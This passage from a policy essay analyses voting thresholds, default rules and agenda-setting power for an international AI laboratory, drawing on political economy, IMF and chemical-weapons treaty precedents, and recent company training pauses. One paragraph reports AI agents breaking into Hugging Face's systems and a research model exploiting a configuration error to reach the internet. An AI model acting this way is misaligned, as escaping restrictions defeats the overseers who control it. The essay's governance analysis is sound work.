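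The treaty could instead make every permission to train expire after a month. Member 5 would again vote to halt now, because next month's run would need seven votes however Member 5 voted today. In the mixed case the run would stay off. Both arrangements encourage members to vote on the present evidence, but when next month's evidence is disputed, monthly expiry favours the cautious governments, while the other arrangement favours the bolder ones.

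Dziuda and Loeper use this argument to support sunset clauses, which end a law or programme on a set date unless legislators renew it. They distinguish automatic clauses from those that legislators must agree to attach each time. Only an automatic clause fully prevents today's vote from setting tomorrow's default. In 24 American states, such clauses end certain public agencies unless the legislature acts. If the laboratory's members had to negotiate an expiry date for every halt, their dispute over whether it should be permanent would continue in those negotiations.

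A fixed default can suit some conditions and not others. Dziuda and Loeper show that a default chosen separately for each set of conditions gives the members at least as much total benefit as an endogenous status quo. A single default for all conditions may give them less if conditions last long enough for the members to adapt. The laboratory could link the default to the risk estimate, so that a run continues by default below 3% and freezes above it, but this would give the members a reason to argue about the estimate. Some governments could also lose even if the total benefit rose, so the members might never agree on the defaults.

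Some measures should last until the members change them. *Mandatory versus Discretionary Spending* (Bowen, Chen and Eraslan, 2014) models two parties that divide a budget between a public good and payments to their own supporters. Spending on the public good is higher when it continues by default than when it lapses each year. Both parties can expect to be better off with continuing spending if they are patient, power changes hands often and their preferences are not too far apart. By analogy, the laboratory's budget for safety tests could continue by default even if permission to train expired every month.

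### The thirty-day clause in the MIRI draft

Under the MIRI draft, the head of its technical body, the Director-General, may immediately change the limits on training, the size of computer cluster that requires monitoring, or the boundaries of banned research if waiting would pose a security risk. The change expires after thirty days unless the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto, approves it.

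Suppose researchers discover a much more efficient training method, and the Director-General lowers the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^23. On the thirtieth day, the United States votes to keep the lower limit and China does not. The limit returns to 10^24, even though the new method makes runs at that limit more dangerous than before. A government that dislikes an emergency measure therefore only has to wait for it to expire. If its veto over the technical body also applied during the thirty days, it might not have to wait.

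The time limit helps because governments would probably not let an official impose a permanent restriction alone, and they can more easily tolerate a mistaken one if it ends within a month. Deciding whether to extend the restriction is harder. The draft gives no end date for a change that the Council approves, and the Council decides by consensus, so either government could later refuse to restore the old limit. A government that would accept three more months may therefore reject an indefinite extension, for the same reason member 5 rejected the halt.

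The drafters could let the Council approve fixed-length extensions, or let a restriction stand until both governments vote to remove it. The second option is the remedy suggested earlier for pauses and has the same drawbacks. The clause also leaves open whether the Director-General may issue the same change again on the thirty-first day. If so, one official could keep a restriction in force against a government's wishes, at least until that government used its veto.

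### How OpenAI's pauses ended

OpenAI paused training twice in 2026. These were one company's decisions, not votes, but they show different ways a pause can end. The first pause came after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July. For two weeks, the company stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It held back its largest planned run for longer. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), that run restarted on 28 August, after new safety and security requirements were in place, while some smaller experiments remained on hold.

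OpenAI paused training again in September, with no end date. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted that this was the second pause in three months. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident that additional safeguards were in place, and that it expected to need more pauses.

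OpenAI resumed training its frontier models on 1 October, eleven days after the pause began, according to the company's statement in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The article attributes the pause to a research model that had used a configuration error to reach the internet. Before restarting, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments and fixed the flaws they found. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, the safety evaluators METR and Redwood Research had described vulnerabilities they found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

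In both cases the company that wanted to resume training also judged whether resuming was safe. The evidence that the safeguards improved comes mostly from OpenAI. In a joint laboratory, a pause "until safeguards are adequate" would need a rule about who decides when they are.

OpenAI has adopted a stricter default for individual alarms. If its monitoring system reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have thirty minutes to show that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity, even if no one has proved that the danger is real.

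Anthropic has since used both a date and a condition. UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model* (2026) reports that the company delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety and security. Again, the company itself will judge whether that progress is enough.

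Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, for an industry-wide ceiling on capability that developers would not exceed until they could monitor their models better. No companies had agreed to it, and they would first need a common way to measure capability. If the laboratory's nine members adopted such a ceiling, they would also need a default for when they disagreed about monitoring. If it took seven votes to declare the monitoring good enough, three governments with doubts could keep the ceiling in place. But three governments eager to proceed could end the ceiling if it expired on a set date unless seven members voted to keep it.

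## The power of whoever drafts the proposal

The agenda setter, the actor who decides which proposal is put to the vote, can take advantage of members that dislike the reversion point.

### Take it or leave it

Romer and Rosenthal (1978), in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*, modelled a public agency that wants to spend as much as possible and proposes a budget to voters. The voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, spending goes to a level set by law, called the reversion point. Competition between proposals would normally lead to the level that the median voter prefers. Because the agency makes the only proposal, it can ask for the largest budget that a majority finds no worse than the reversion point.

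Suppose the laboratory's members again have ideal levels of activity from 1 to 9, member 9 drafts the only proposal, and indifferent members vote yes. If the reversion point *s* is below the pivot's ideal point *m*, the pivot will accept anything up to 2*m* − *s*, which is as far above *m* as *s* is below it. When seven votes are required, the pivot is member 3. If rejection means no activity, *s* is 0 and member 3 accepts up to 6. If rejection leaves activity at 2, the limit is 4. If rejection leaves an unrestricted run going at level 10, all nine members prefer 9 to 10, so member 9 gets its ideal level.

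| Level if the proposal fails | Result with five votes required | With seven | With nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 6 | 2 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 3 |
| 10 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

A threshold of seven therefore fully protects member 3 only if member 3 is content with the reversion point. If the reversion point is 0, member 3 ends up with twice the activity it wants and is no better off than with none. If the reversion point is 10, the outcome depends on who drafts the proposal, and the threshold makes no difference. If member 1 drafted it, it could bring the level down to 4, the lowest that member 7, the pivot for a reduction, would accept.

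Romer and Rosenthal conclude that voters can be better off if the agency may levy some tax without their approval, because rejecting a proposal then does less damage. They call this conclusion seemingly perverse. In the laboratory example, a treaty that allowed activity at level 2 without a vote would lead to a final level of 4, while a treaty that allowed no activity without a vote would lead to 6.

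The drafter's power complicates the case for letting permission to train expire. In the 1970s the US Congress considered making federal programmes justify their budgets from zero at least every five years. Romer and Rosenthal warned that this could strengthen the agencies, since legislators would approve a large budget rather than let an important programme end. Similarly, if governments want some activity to continue, a contractor could use an expiring permit to get them to approve more than they want. The contractor would not have this leverage if the government with the deciding vote were content with no activity.

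### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon's school districts provided a test of the model. A district could raise a limited amount of tax without a vote but needed voters' approval to spend more. The limit was based on its 1916 spending, increased by 6% a year, so it had little to do with current needs. In many districts the limit was too low to run the schools, and some closed them for several months after voters rejected the budget.

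Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied the 1971–72 budgets of 111 school districts. They used family income, the tax cost of school spending and the number of students per family to estimate how much voters would want to spend, and tested whether the reversion point also affected the proposals. Districts whose reversion point was just below an estimated shutdown level of $211 per student proposed budgets 14.3% higher than districts just above it. The standard error implies a range of roughly 4% to 25%.

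Above the shutdown level, however, proposals rose with the reversion point, whereas the basic model predicts that they would fall. Ladha and colleagues note that the prediction becomes ambiguous if the agency doesn't know who will vote.

A later change in the law tests this more directly. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its proposal could still spend at least as much as the year before, not adjusted for inflation. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found that this sharply limited the districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the reversion point.

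Voters also behaved as if they were unaware of state grants to their schools, so districts could add the grants to their budgets instead of lowering local taxes. Ladha and colleagues estimate that the grants raised proposed spending by about 30%, roughly twice the effect of a reversion point below the shutdown level.

Nine governments with technical advisers should be harder to exploit than thousands of taxpayers. Romer, Rosenthal and Munley (1987), in *Economic Incentives and Political Institutions*, found that large school districts in New York behaved like budget-maximisers, while small ones stayed closer to what the median voter wanted. But a school budget is much easier to understand than the safety of a new AI model.

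### Amendments and rival drafts

The right to amend a proposal weakens its drafter more when amendments need fewer votes. Suppose the reversion point is 0 and member 9 proposes 6. If an amendment needs seven votes, the proposal stays at 6, because only five members want less. If five votes are enough, members 1 to 5 can lower the proposal to 5, which then passes with seven votes. If three votes are enough for amendments that reduce activity, members 1 to 3 can lower it to 3.

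In *The Power of the European Parliament as a Conditional Agenda Setter* (1994), Tsebelis analysed a procedure that made some proposals especially hard to amend. The European Parliament could propose changes to a law. If the European Commission accepted them, the Council of Ministers could adopt them by qualified majority but needed unanimity to modify them. Tsebelis called the Parliament a conditional agenda setter because it had this advantage only under certain conditions, including the Commission's support.

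In the laboratory, a draft with the technical board's support might need seven votes to pass and nine to amend. Any amendment to a draft between 1 and 9 would then fail, because at least one member would object. If the reversion point were 0, member 9 could propose a level of 6 and get it passed, just as if the treaty banned amendments. A cautious drafter would have the same advantage. A draft that set the level at 2 would pass, and members 1 and 2 could each block an increase that the other seven wanted.

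Members can also limit the drafter's power by allowing rival proposals. Under the procedure in *Propose or Vote* (2025), each member chooses whether to propose or vote. If two members propose, the others choose between their proposals. If more than two want to propose, a lottery selects two of them. An extreme proposal is then risky because a moderate rival can defeat it. More extreme proposals can succeed when the number of members is even, so admitting a tenth state to the laboratory could weaken this protection.

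A rival deployment plan would also need engineers who understood the model and had access to it. If only the contractor had such staff, the other members could have the right to propose an alternative but be unable to write one in practice. They could pay for a second technical team, though this would reduce secrecy somewhat.

### Repeated offers

A drafter that loses a vote does not always ask for less the next time. Romer and Rosenthal (1979), in *Bureaucrats Versus Voters*, predicted that an agency with several chances would start high and lower its proposal after each defeat. In the Oregon sample, 42 of the 111 districts lost their first vote, but only 10 of them then cut the proposal by more than 2%. Sixteen resubmitted the same budget and three increased it slightly. All 42 eventually won approval. Ladha and colleagues suggest that, as school closures approached, supporters became more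 likely to vote and some opponents changed their minds. A contractor could similarly resubmit the same plan as a permit's expiry date approached.

Repeated proposals can even strengthen the drafter if each one that passes becomes the policy that stays in place should the next one fail. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* (2022) shows that the drafter can then have dictatorial power, as long as it can nearly always find a change that benefits both itself and enough voters to pass it. Linking unrelated issues makes such changes easier to find.

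Suppose nine members have 10 units of computing time each, proposals need seven votes to pass, and member 9 makes all the proposals. It first proposes to take everything from two members, give one unit to each of the other six and keep the remaining 14. Seven members gain, so the proposal passes. Member 9 then proposes to take everything from two of those six and give one unit each to the other four and to the two members that have nothing. If it continues this way, it has 78 of the 90 units after the fourth vote. The example assumes that members consider only the current vote, and real governments would probably notice the pattern. But a threshold of seven may still not be enough protection if a single drafter can keep reopening the same question.

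If members vote only on the level of activity, member 9 would gain nothing from repeated offers, because once the level reaches 3, no further increase can win seven votes. To get more activity, member 9 would have to offer something else in return, such as computing time.

### Test results as a bargaining tool

The laboratory's contractor or technical staff would probably write the deployment proposals and run the safety tests. *Persuasion in Veto Bargaining* (Kim, Kim and Van Weelden, 2023) studies a drafter who can also design the evidence a veto player sees. It finds that the drafter's best choice is either to provide no information or to run a test with two possible results. The power to design the test helps the drafter when its interests are likely to differ enough from the veto player's.

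Suppose member 3 believes a model has an 80% chance of being safe and will approve it only if that chance is at least 90%. A perfect test would lead to approval 80% of the time. The staff could instead choose a test that passes every safe model and 44% of dangerous ones. A model that passed would be 90% likely to be safe, so member 3 would approve it, and the chance of approval would rise to 89%. The staff could tell member 3 exactly how the test works and still deploy some dangerous models that a better test would have caught. To prevent this, the members would have to choose the tests themselves or commission their own.

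The pivot is in a stronger position if the drafter doesn't know how much the pivot will accept. A contractor that expects member 3 to reject a large deployment may prefer to offer a choice of several sizes. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (2020) finds that a drafter facing this uncertainty may do best to offer the full range of options, so the veto player often gets its favourite. Governments might record their risk limits before a run as a check on their own bias, and this is a reason to keep those limits secret. A contractor that could read them would know how much risk the governments would accept.

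Studies of shareholder votes suggest that control over proposals also matters in practice. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* (2026) reviews this research and reports that management's proposals pass at very high rates and that management wins an unusually large share of close votes. The high pass rate alone proves little, because managers may avoid proposals they expect to lose. The close votes are better evidence that managers can secure the last few votes they need.

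A contractor may also be able to make the reversion point worse, which Romer and Rosenthal's model rules out. Suppose the treaty would allow a small deployment at level 2 if the main proposal failed, but the contractor has not prepared one. Rejection would then mean no deployment, and member 3 would accept a proposal as high as 6 instead of 4. The members could guard against this by requiring the contractor to have the smaller deployment ready before they vote.

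### Who could table a halt?

A stop threshold of three has little value if three members can't force a vote on halting. In the earlier example of members' risk limits, member 1 wants to halt at 1%, member 2 at 2%, and so on up to member 9 at 9%. If only the chair can introduce a motion and member 9 is the chair, the run continues until the estimated risk reaches 9%, although three members have wanted to stop since 3%. If introducing a motion takes five signatures, halting the run takes the support of five members, even though three votes would pass the motion.

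Delay can have a similar effect. If the chair can postpone a vote for two weeks while the estimate rises by one percentage point a week, a run that three members wanted to stop at 3% continues until 5%. The treaty could let any member propose a halt and require a vote within a day. The motion would still need three votes, so no single government could stop the run, but frequent votes would increase the risk of halting a safe one.

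Supporters of a run could use the right to amend, which protects members from an overreaching contractor, to weaken a motion to halt it. If five votes can amend the motion, the run's six supporters could change "stop the run" to "request a report". A fixed text that nobody may amend would prevent this. Limits on repeated motions, which stop a minority from renewing a halt indefinitely, could also be used to prevent a halt. Member 9 could propose one while the risk estimate was still 1%, knowing it would fail, and so block any further motion for thirty days. The treaty could prevent this by allowing a new vote whenever the estimate rose.

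Members also need accurate information to know whether to vote for a halt. Four governments want to halt if the true estimate is 4.5%, but if the contractor reports 2.5%, only members 1 and 2 do, and the motion fails even with a threshold of three. The right of three members to demand test results, suggested earlier as a use for submajority rules, would therefore have to include the raw data and access for their own evaluators. Hastings-Woodhouse's plan would let technical staff trigger a pause themselves, which helps if they are worried and willing to act, but not if they share the contractor's wish to continue.

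A cautious body could also misuse control of the agenda. If only a safety board could propose deployments and it never did, activity would stay at 0 even though all nine governments wanted some. The members could let seven governments force a vote on a deployment without the board's consent, but they would then need another source for the safety evidence the board normally provides.

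## Measuring power to block and power to initiate

Under a threshold of seven, any three members can block a run together, but this does not show how much power one member has alone. Power indices measure that by counting the cases in which a single member's vote would change the result. They do not account for what the members want or who drafts the proposals.

A member has a swing when a coalition loses without the member and wins once the member joins. If a run needs seven of nine votes, a member has a swing when exactly six of the other eight vote in favour. Those eight can vote in 2^8 = 256 ways, of which 28 contain exactly six supporters, so the member's vote is decisive in 28/256, or 10.9%, of cases. This fraction is the Penrose–Banzhaf index, which Lionel Penrose invented in 1946 and John Banzhaf rediscovered in 1965.

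Power indices are most revealing where votes are unequal. Before 1973, Luxembourg had one vote in the Council of Ministers of the European Economic Community, but that vote could never change the outcome, however the other countries voted (Leech 2002, *Voting Power in the Governance of the International Monetary Fund*).

The Penrose–Banzhaf index has a serious gap when used to choose a threshold. If a motion needs only three votes, a member is decisive when exactly two of the other eight support the motion. This can also happen in 28 ways, so the index is again 10.9%, even though a member's power to block and power to initiate are very different under the two rules.

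### Coleman's three measures

The sociologist James Coleman treated blocking an action and bringing one about as separate powers. Coleman (1968), in *Control of Collectivities and the Power of a Collectivity to Act*, a paper that appeared in its final form in 1971, proposed three measures:

- the body's power to act is the number of winning coalitions divided by 2^*n*, the number of ways *n* members can vote;
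- a member's power to prevent action is its number of swings divided by the number of winning coalitions;
- a member's power to initiate action is its number of swings divided by the number of losing coalitions.

With nine members and a threshold of seven, 46 of the 512 possible coalitions win (36 with seven members, nine with eight and one with all nine). The power to act is 46/512, or 0.090. Each member's power to prevent action is 28/46, or 0.609, and its power to initiate action is 28/466, or 0.060. If every member voted by tossing a coin, 9% of proposals would pass. By switching sides, a given member could have defeated 61% of the proposals that passed and made 6% of the failed ones pass.

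| Votes required, of nine | Body's power to act | Member's power to prevent | Member's power to initiate | Penrose–Banzhaf index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.004 |
| 3 | 0.910 | 0.060 | 0.609 | 0.109 |
| 5 | 0.500 | 0.273 | 0.273 | 0.273 |
| 6 | 0.254 | 0.431 | 0.147 | 0.219 |
| 7 | 0.090 | 0.609 | 0.060 | 0.109 |
| 9 | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.004 |

The Penrose–Banzhaf index is the harmonic mean of a member's power to block and power to initiate, an average that stays close to the smaller of the two. The index is therefore low whenever either power is low, and a reader cannot tell from the index alone which one it is.

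Most work on power indices considers only thresholds of at least half, so that two opposing groups can never both win. Leech (2002), in *The Use of Coleman's Power Indices*, calls this restriction "little more than a bad habit", because many real bodies let a few members commit everyone. Anyone in a building can raise the fire alarm, so each person's power to initiate is 1 and nobody has much power to prevent it. In Leech's other example, any one of a group of farmers beside a stream can pollute it, but cleaning it up would probably take a majority vote. A laboratory would have a similar problem if any member could start a run but halting one took five votes.

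### Seven votes to start and three to halt

The rows for three and seven votes have the two individual powers swapped, and their figures for the power to act add up to 1. When everyone votes, three members are enough either to pass a halt or to block a start. Under (7, 3), a member therefore has the same power to bring about a halt as to prevent a start, 0.609. This symmetry holds for any pair of thresholds that adds up to *n* + 1.

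Under other pairs, the two powers differ. Under (7, 5), a worried member still has a power of 0.609 to prevent a start, but its power to initiate a halt is only 0.273. Under (7, 7), its power to initiate a halt falls to 0.060. A government that wants runs to go ahead has a power of 0.060 to initiate a start under all three pairs, but its power to prevent a halt rises from 0.060 under (7, 3) to 0.273 under (7, 5) and 0.609 under (7, 7). The two sides would therefore be bargaining mostly over the stop threshold.

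Leech observes that some constitutions should make decisions difficult, to protect minorities from a majority, while others need to allow quick responses to events. The laboratory needs starting a run to be difficult and halting one to be quick. Admitting more members would make starting slightly harder and halting slightly easier. With twelve members, and thresholds of three quarters to start and one third to halt, the power to start falls from 0.090 to 0.073 and the power to halt rises from 0.910 to 0.927. Coleman found a similar effect in the United Nations Security Council. Its original rules left it "nearly immobilized", and its later enlargement reduced its power to act even further.

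### Who could pass a major decision under Forethought's plan?

In Forethought's plan, countries would vote according to their ownership share in the project. The United States would hold 52% and the eight other founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries "in good standing", meaning those that agree not to train frontier models outside the project. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23% would be for sale in stages to other countries and to companies, but companies would get no votes.

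Ordinary decisions need a simple majority, which the United States holds on its own, so it can pass or block any of them. Its power to initiate and its power to prevent are therefore both 1, and everyone else's are 0. Forethought wants this partly for speed, and relies on a stricter rule for major decisions to limit American power.

But the note contains two versions of that rule. Its summary requires two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founding members (six of nine). The draft treaty in its appendix requires only two thirds of the votes.

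The missing clause matters most if companies buy the whole 23%. If those shares dropped out of the count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two thirds, so under the treaty text it could pass major decisions alone. The same would be true before any of the 23% was sold, if unsold shares didn't count either. The American share would drop below two thirds once other countries had bought more than one point. But excluding a willing investor from membership is itself a major decision, so the United States could use its initial two-thirds share to keep such buyers out.

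The result also depends on whether the 10% of equity for countries in good standing carries votes. The draft gives votes in proportion to equity, which suggests that these shares do, but it lists influence over decisions as a benefit for members only. If these shares carried no votes, the United States would start with 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%. If the treaty instead counted votes as a share of all equity, including shares that cannot vote, the United States would always need partners with another 14.7 points.

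A rough calculation shows how much each part of the rule constrains the United States. For the 52% case, it assumes that other countries buy all the shares for sale, the eight other founders split their 15% equally, and eleven more countries hold 3% each.

| Requirement for a major decision | US share of votes | Power to act | US power to initiate | Each other founder's power to prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
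| Two thirds of votes | 67.5% | 0.500 | 1.000 | 0 |
| Two thirds of votes | 52% | 0.471 | 0.891 | 0.020 |
| Two thirds of votes and of founders | 67.5% | 0.182 | 0.222 | 0.376 |
| Two thirds of votes and of founders | 52% | 0.181 | 0.221 | 0.377 |

The United States can block a major decision in every row. Requiring two thirds of the votes hardly limits its power to initiate one, even when it holds 52% of the votes, because it needs less than a third of the other countries' votes and has many possible partners. Nearly all of the constraint comes from requiring the founders' consent, which lets four founders block a deployment even if they hold less than a tenth of the votes. Without that requirement, the other eight founders together hold too few votes to block one in either case.

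Some founders might not take part in the vote, because a country needs more than 1% of the investment for a seat on the board of governors. Splitting the 15% equally would give each of the eight countries about 1.9%, but splitting it by the size of their economies would probably leave New Zealand without a seat.

Forethought hopes that the eight other founders will form a coalition before they negotiate with the United States. Coleman's analysis suggests that a coalition's effect on the whole body depends on how the coalition decides its own vote. Suppose the eight always vote together and the summary's version of the rule applies, with the United States at 67.5%. If the eight support a deployment whenever at least five of them favour it, the project's power to act stays at 0.182. If they require unanimity among themselves, it falls to 0.002. If they need only three in favour, it rises to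 0.428.

### Halting a run under the same plan

The plan does not list a halt among its major decisions. A lawyer could argue that a halt still belongs there, because the draft introduces the list with the word "include", or that halting a run for breaking the rules counts as enforcement, which is on the list. On the plainest reading, though, a halt is an ordinary decision, so the United States could order one alone or keep a run going against the votes of everyone else.

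The plan would therefore make stopping easier than starting, at least for deployments under the summary's rule, but only for one member. If Japan, Germany and Britain were alarmed by a model that the United States wanted to keep, they could not win the vote.

The draft also requires a responsible scaling policy, which ties further development to safety measures and must be approved by a two-thirds majority of the votes. The policy could list test results that stop a run automatically. But somebody would still have to decide whether a result matched one on the list, and if that were an ordinary decision, the United States would make it.

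The kill switches allow work to be halted without a vote. If the leaders of all nine founders have access, and any one of them can shut down every data centre, the rule is the same as for the fire alarm. Each leader's power to initiate a halt is 1, and the United States has almost no power to prevent one. The unilateralist's curse would apply, so leaders could often halt good runs by mistake. One leader could then halt work even though the formal threshold is a majority of shares, and the plan does not explain how the two rules fit together. For example, the United States might vote to restart a run an hour after another leader had stopped it.

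Forethought proposes the switches to defend against an American seizure of the data centres, not to settle disputes about safety, so the treaty would need to specify whether a leader may use one because of an alarming test. Half of the computing power would be on American territory, where the United States might be able to disable a switch before anyone used it. Forethought concedes that the United States might refuse the switches, and suggests that each founder could instead own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. A founder that did this would lose its own hardware, and might damage a run without stopping it.

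Any four founders might also be able to block a deployment by refusing to decrypt the model's weights. If this proves technically feasible, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, and decryption would require two thirds of them to agree. This works like a vote with a threshold of six, so each founder has a power to prevent of 0.431, regardless of the American share of the equity. The arrangement would provide much of the protection missing from the treaty text. But unless the founders had to renew their consent regularly, it might not help with a training run already under way, because the project has to use the weights to train the model.

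### The American veto at the IMF

The International Monetary Fund (IMF) also gives its largest contributor the most votes and requires a supermajority for its most important decisions. Leech used the 1999 voting weights to calculate power indices for the Board of Governors, on which all 178 member countries sat. The United States had 17.55% of the votes. Under a simple majority rule, it had 25.4% of the power, measured as its share of all members' swings. Under the 85% threshold for special decisions, its share fell to 3.57%, almost the same as Japan's, although Japan had only 6.3% of the votes.

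Power is more equal under the higher threshold because nearly everyone's vote becomes necessary. Coleman's measures show what this costs the United States.

| Majority required at the IMF | Power to act | US power to prevent | US power to initiate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.500 | 0.764 | 0.764 |
| 60% | 0.219 | 0.983 | 0.276 |
| 70% | 0.032 | 0.9999 | 0.033 |
| 85% | 0.00001 | 1 | 0.00001 |

A threshold of 60% already gives the United States nearly complete power to block. Raising the threshold to 85%, which guarantees a veto, adds less than two percentage points of blocking power and removes practically all of the country's power to initiate.

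John Maynard Keynes, who led the British delegation in the negotiations over the IMF, made a similar argument in 1943. The Americans then expected to have a third of the votes and proposed a four-fifths majority for major decisions, which would give them a veto. Keynes warned that a small group could use the same rule against them. Gold-producing countries, for instance, might stop the United States from raising the gold value of the dollar. The Americans kept their veto anyway, and in 1969 the IMF raised the threshold from 80% to 85% so that they could keep the veto while contributing less money.

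Leech recommends simple majority for all IMF decisions, which he argues would make the organisation more effective and the United States more influential. This advice fits a body whose members mostly want it to act. A government that regards a mistaken deployment as much worse than a delay would willingly give up power to initiate in exchange for a veto. But judging by the IMF's experience, an 85% threshold to stop a run would leave the laboratory almost unable to stop one, and the country that insisted on the threshold would have its own motions to halt blocked as easily as anyone else's.

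Governments may ask for too many vetoes. A study co-written by Rablen (2018) examined the negotiations over the European Union's voting rule in the Treaty of Lisbon and found that heads of government weighed losses 4.4 times as heavily as gains. Leaders this averse to loss design rules with too much power to block and too little to initiate. By the earlier formula, a ratio of 4.4 would require eight of nine votes to start a run. That threshold makes sense if an unwanted run is 4.4 times as bad as losing a wanted one, but not if the ratio only reflects how leaders feel about any loss. Leaders who saw a halt as a loss would also demand a veto over halts, so the rule would be closer to (8, 8) than (8, 2).

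Formal votes at the IMF are rare, since its members prefer consensus. Leech argues that governments still bargain with the voting rule in mind, and seldom need a vote because everyone already knows what the result would be. If so, an American government that could win every ordinary vote in the AI project would seldom need to call one.

### Do the indices ignore too much?

Garrett and Tsebelis (1999), in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?*, object that power indices either ignore what governments want or include it in ways that give unstable and misleading results. They add that no index can account for the strategic effects of procedure, especially the power to set the agenda. The running example supports both objections. Every member has the same index score, yet member 3 decides every vote on starting work when seven votes are required, and member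 9 gained a great deal by drafting the only proposal.

Leech considers this a straw man. He uses the indices to design institutions, not to predict behaviour, and he assumes random votes because each member has the right to vote either way. *The voting power approach* answers a harsher critic, Max Albert, who had argued that the indices are a branch of probability theory that political scientists can safely ignore. It agrees that the indices make no falsifiable predictions, but defends them as a theory of measurement. Knowing what a rule allows is useful before anyone knows how the members will vote, which is when Buchanan and Tullock wanted people to choose their rules.

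Garrett and Tsebelis reply in *More Reasons to Resist the Temptation of Power Indices* that the method is unreliable even for that purpose, because its results depend on how one divides up the possible states of the world. In the laboratory's case, Coleman's method treats each of the 512 ways of voting as equally likely, so seven or more members support a run only 9% of the time. Someone who knows just as little about how members will vote could instead treat each number of supporters, from none to nine, as equally likely. Seven or more would then support the run 30% of the time, and each member's power to prevent it would be 0.26 instead of 0.61.

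The symmetry between the thresholds of seven and three remains after this change, since each member's power to initiate a halt also becomes 0.26. That symmetry comes from the thresholds themselves, but the size of the numbers depends on the assumption about how members vote. The tiny figures for the IMF are therefore a poor guide to how often an 85% majority will form among governments that negotiate before voting and often agree.

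Figures of exactly 0 or 1 do not depend on these assumptions either. If a halt is an ordinary decision under Forethought's plan, the other members cannot outvote the United States, whatever they want and however likely they are to agree. The drafters could give them power over halts only by changing the rule, for example by letting three founders order a halt regardless of their shares.

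## Existing organisations whose thresholds depend on direction

Several treaties already let one state or a small group bring about an outcome unless a large majority blocks it. Most of them concern inspections or penalties, and their records show how often governments use such rules and how the losing side evades them.

### Chemical weapons inspections

Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, any member state can request a "challenge inspection" of a site in another member state that it suspects of breaking the treaty. The inspection goes ahead unless the Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) votes to stop it, which requires three quarters of all its members within twelve hours of receiving the request. Members may vote to stop it only if they consider the request "frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope" of the treaty. Neither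 the requesting state nor the suspected state may vote.

The Council has 41 members, and 31 have to vote against an inspection to stop it. An inspection therefore goes ahead if eleven members don't vote against it, whether they support it, abstain or are absent. If both states in the dispute sit on the Council, only 39 members can vote, so nine are enough. Other matters of substance need a two-thirds majority, which is 28 votes, according to the OPCW. If that rule applied to inspections, 14 members could block one.

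The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025) reports that no state had requested a challenge inspection between 1997, when the treaty took effect, and the summer of 2025. It also reports no requests for an investigation of alleged use, a related procedure. Governments asked for other kinds of mission instead, including in Syria, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom. No state requested a challenge inspection even after the 2018 attack on the Syrian town of Douma, which killed about 43 people and injured more than 500. Greengarden (2020) considers that option in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

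In a more recent case, the United States concluded that the Sudanese army had used chemical weapons in 2024. In July 2026 it demanded immediate and unrestricted access for inspectors (The National, *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences*, 2026). But the case has gone through a milder procedure. Sky News Arabia's *منظمة حظر الأسلحة الكيميائية تضع السودان تحت المراقبة* cites an EU statement that the Council was handling it under Article IX(4), which lets a state ask the Council to obtain an explanation from another state. In late November the OPCW's director-general was still waiting for the results of Sudan's own investigation. She said nobody had given her staff detailed information about the allegations (The National, *Sudan shunned by anti-chemical weapons body amid scrutiny of army attacks*, 2026).

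States may not request inspections even when the voting rule makes them easy to start, because the rule removes only one obstacle, the risk of losing the vote. In Coleman's terms, each state has an almost complete power to initiate an inspection, but using that power can be risky. The requesting state has to provide the information behind its suspicion, which may reveal its intelligence sources. If the Council later decides that the request was an abuse, it can consider making that state pay some of the costs. The inspected state can protect sensitive sites unrelated to the treaty and propose alternatives to full access. A guilty government might therefore hide enough to make the report inconclusive, then claim that the inspectors had cleared it. It could also demand an inspection in return. Asking for an explanation or offering technical help carries fewer of these risks.

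Many governments also haven't made all the practical arrangements for a quick inspection. In May 2025, 51 of the 193 member states had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given no information about radio frequencies.

A power can deter violations even if it is never used, and nobody can count the weapons that governments decided not to build. But the attacks in Syria, and those the United States attributes to Sudan, show that the deterrent has limits. Members of an AI laboratory might be just as reluctant to accuse the government that supplies most of their chips. Routine inspections on fixed dates would help, because no member would have to accuse another to start one.

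### The nuclear test ban

The treaty banning nuclear tests makes inspections harder to start than to continue. According to the Centre for International Law's *1996 Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1996), a state that suspects a test can request an inspection, but the Executive Council, which would have 51 members, has to approve it within 96 hours. Later decisions about the same inspection have different thresholds and defaults.

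| Decision | Votes required, of 51 | If too few members vote for it |
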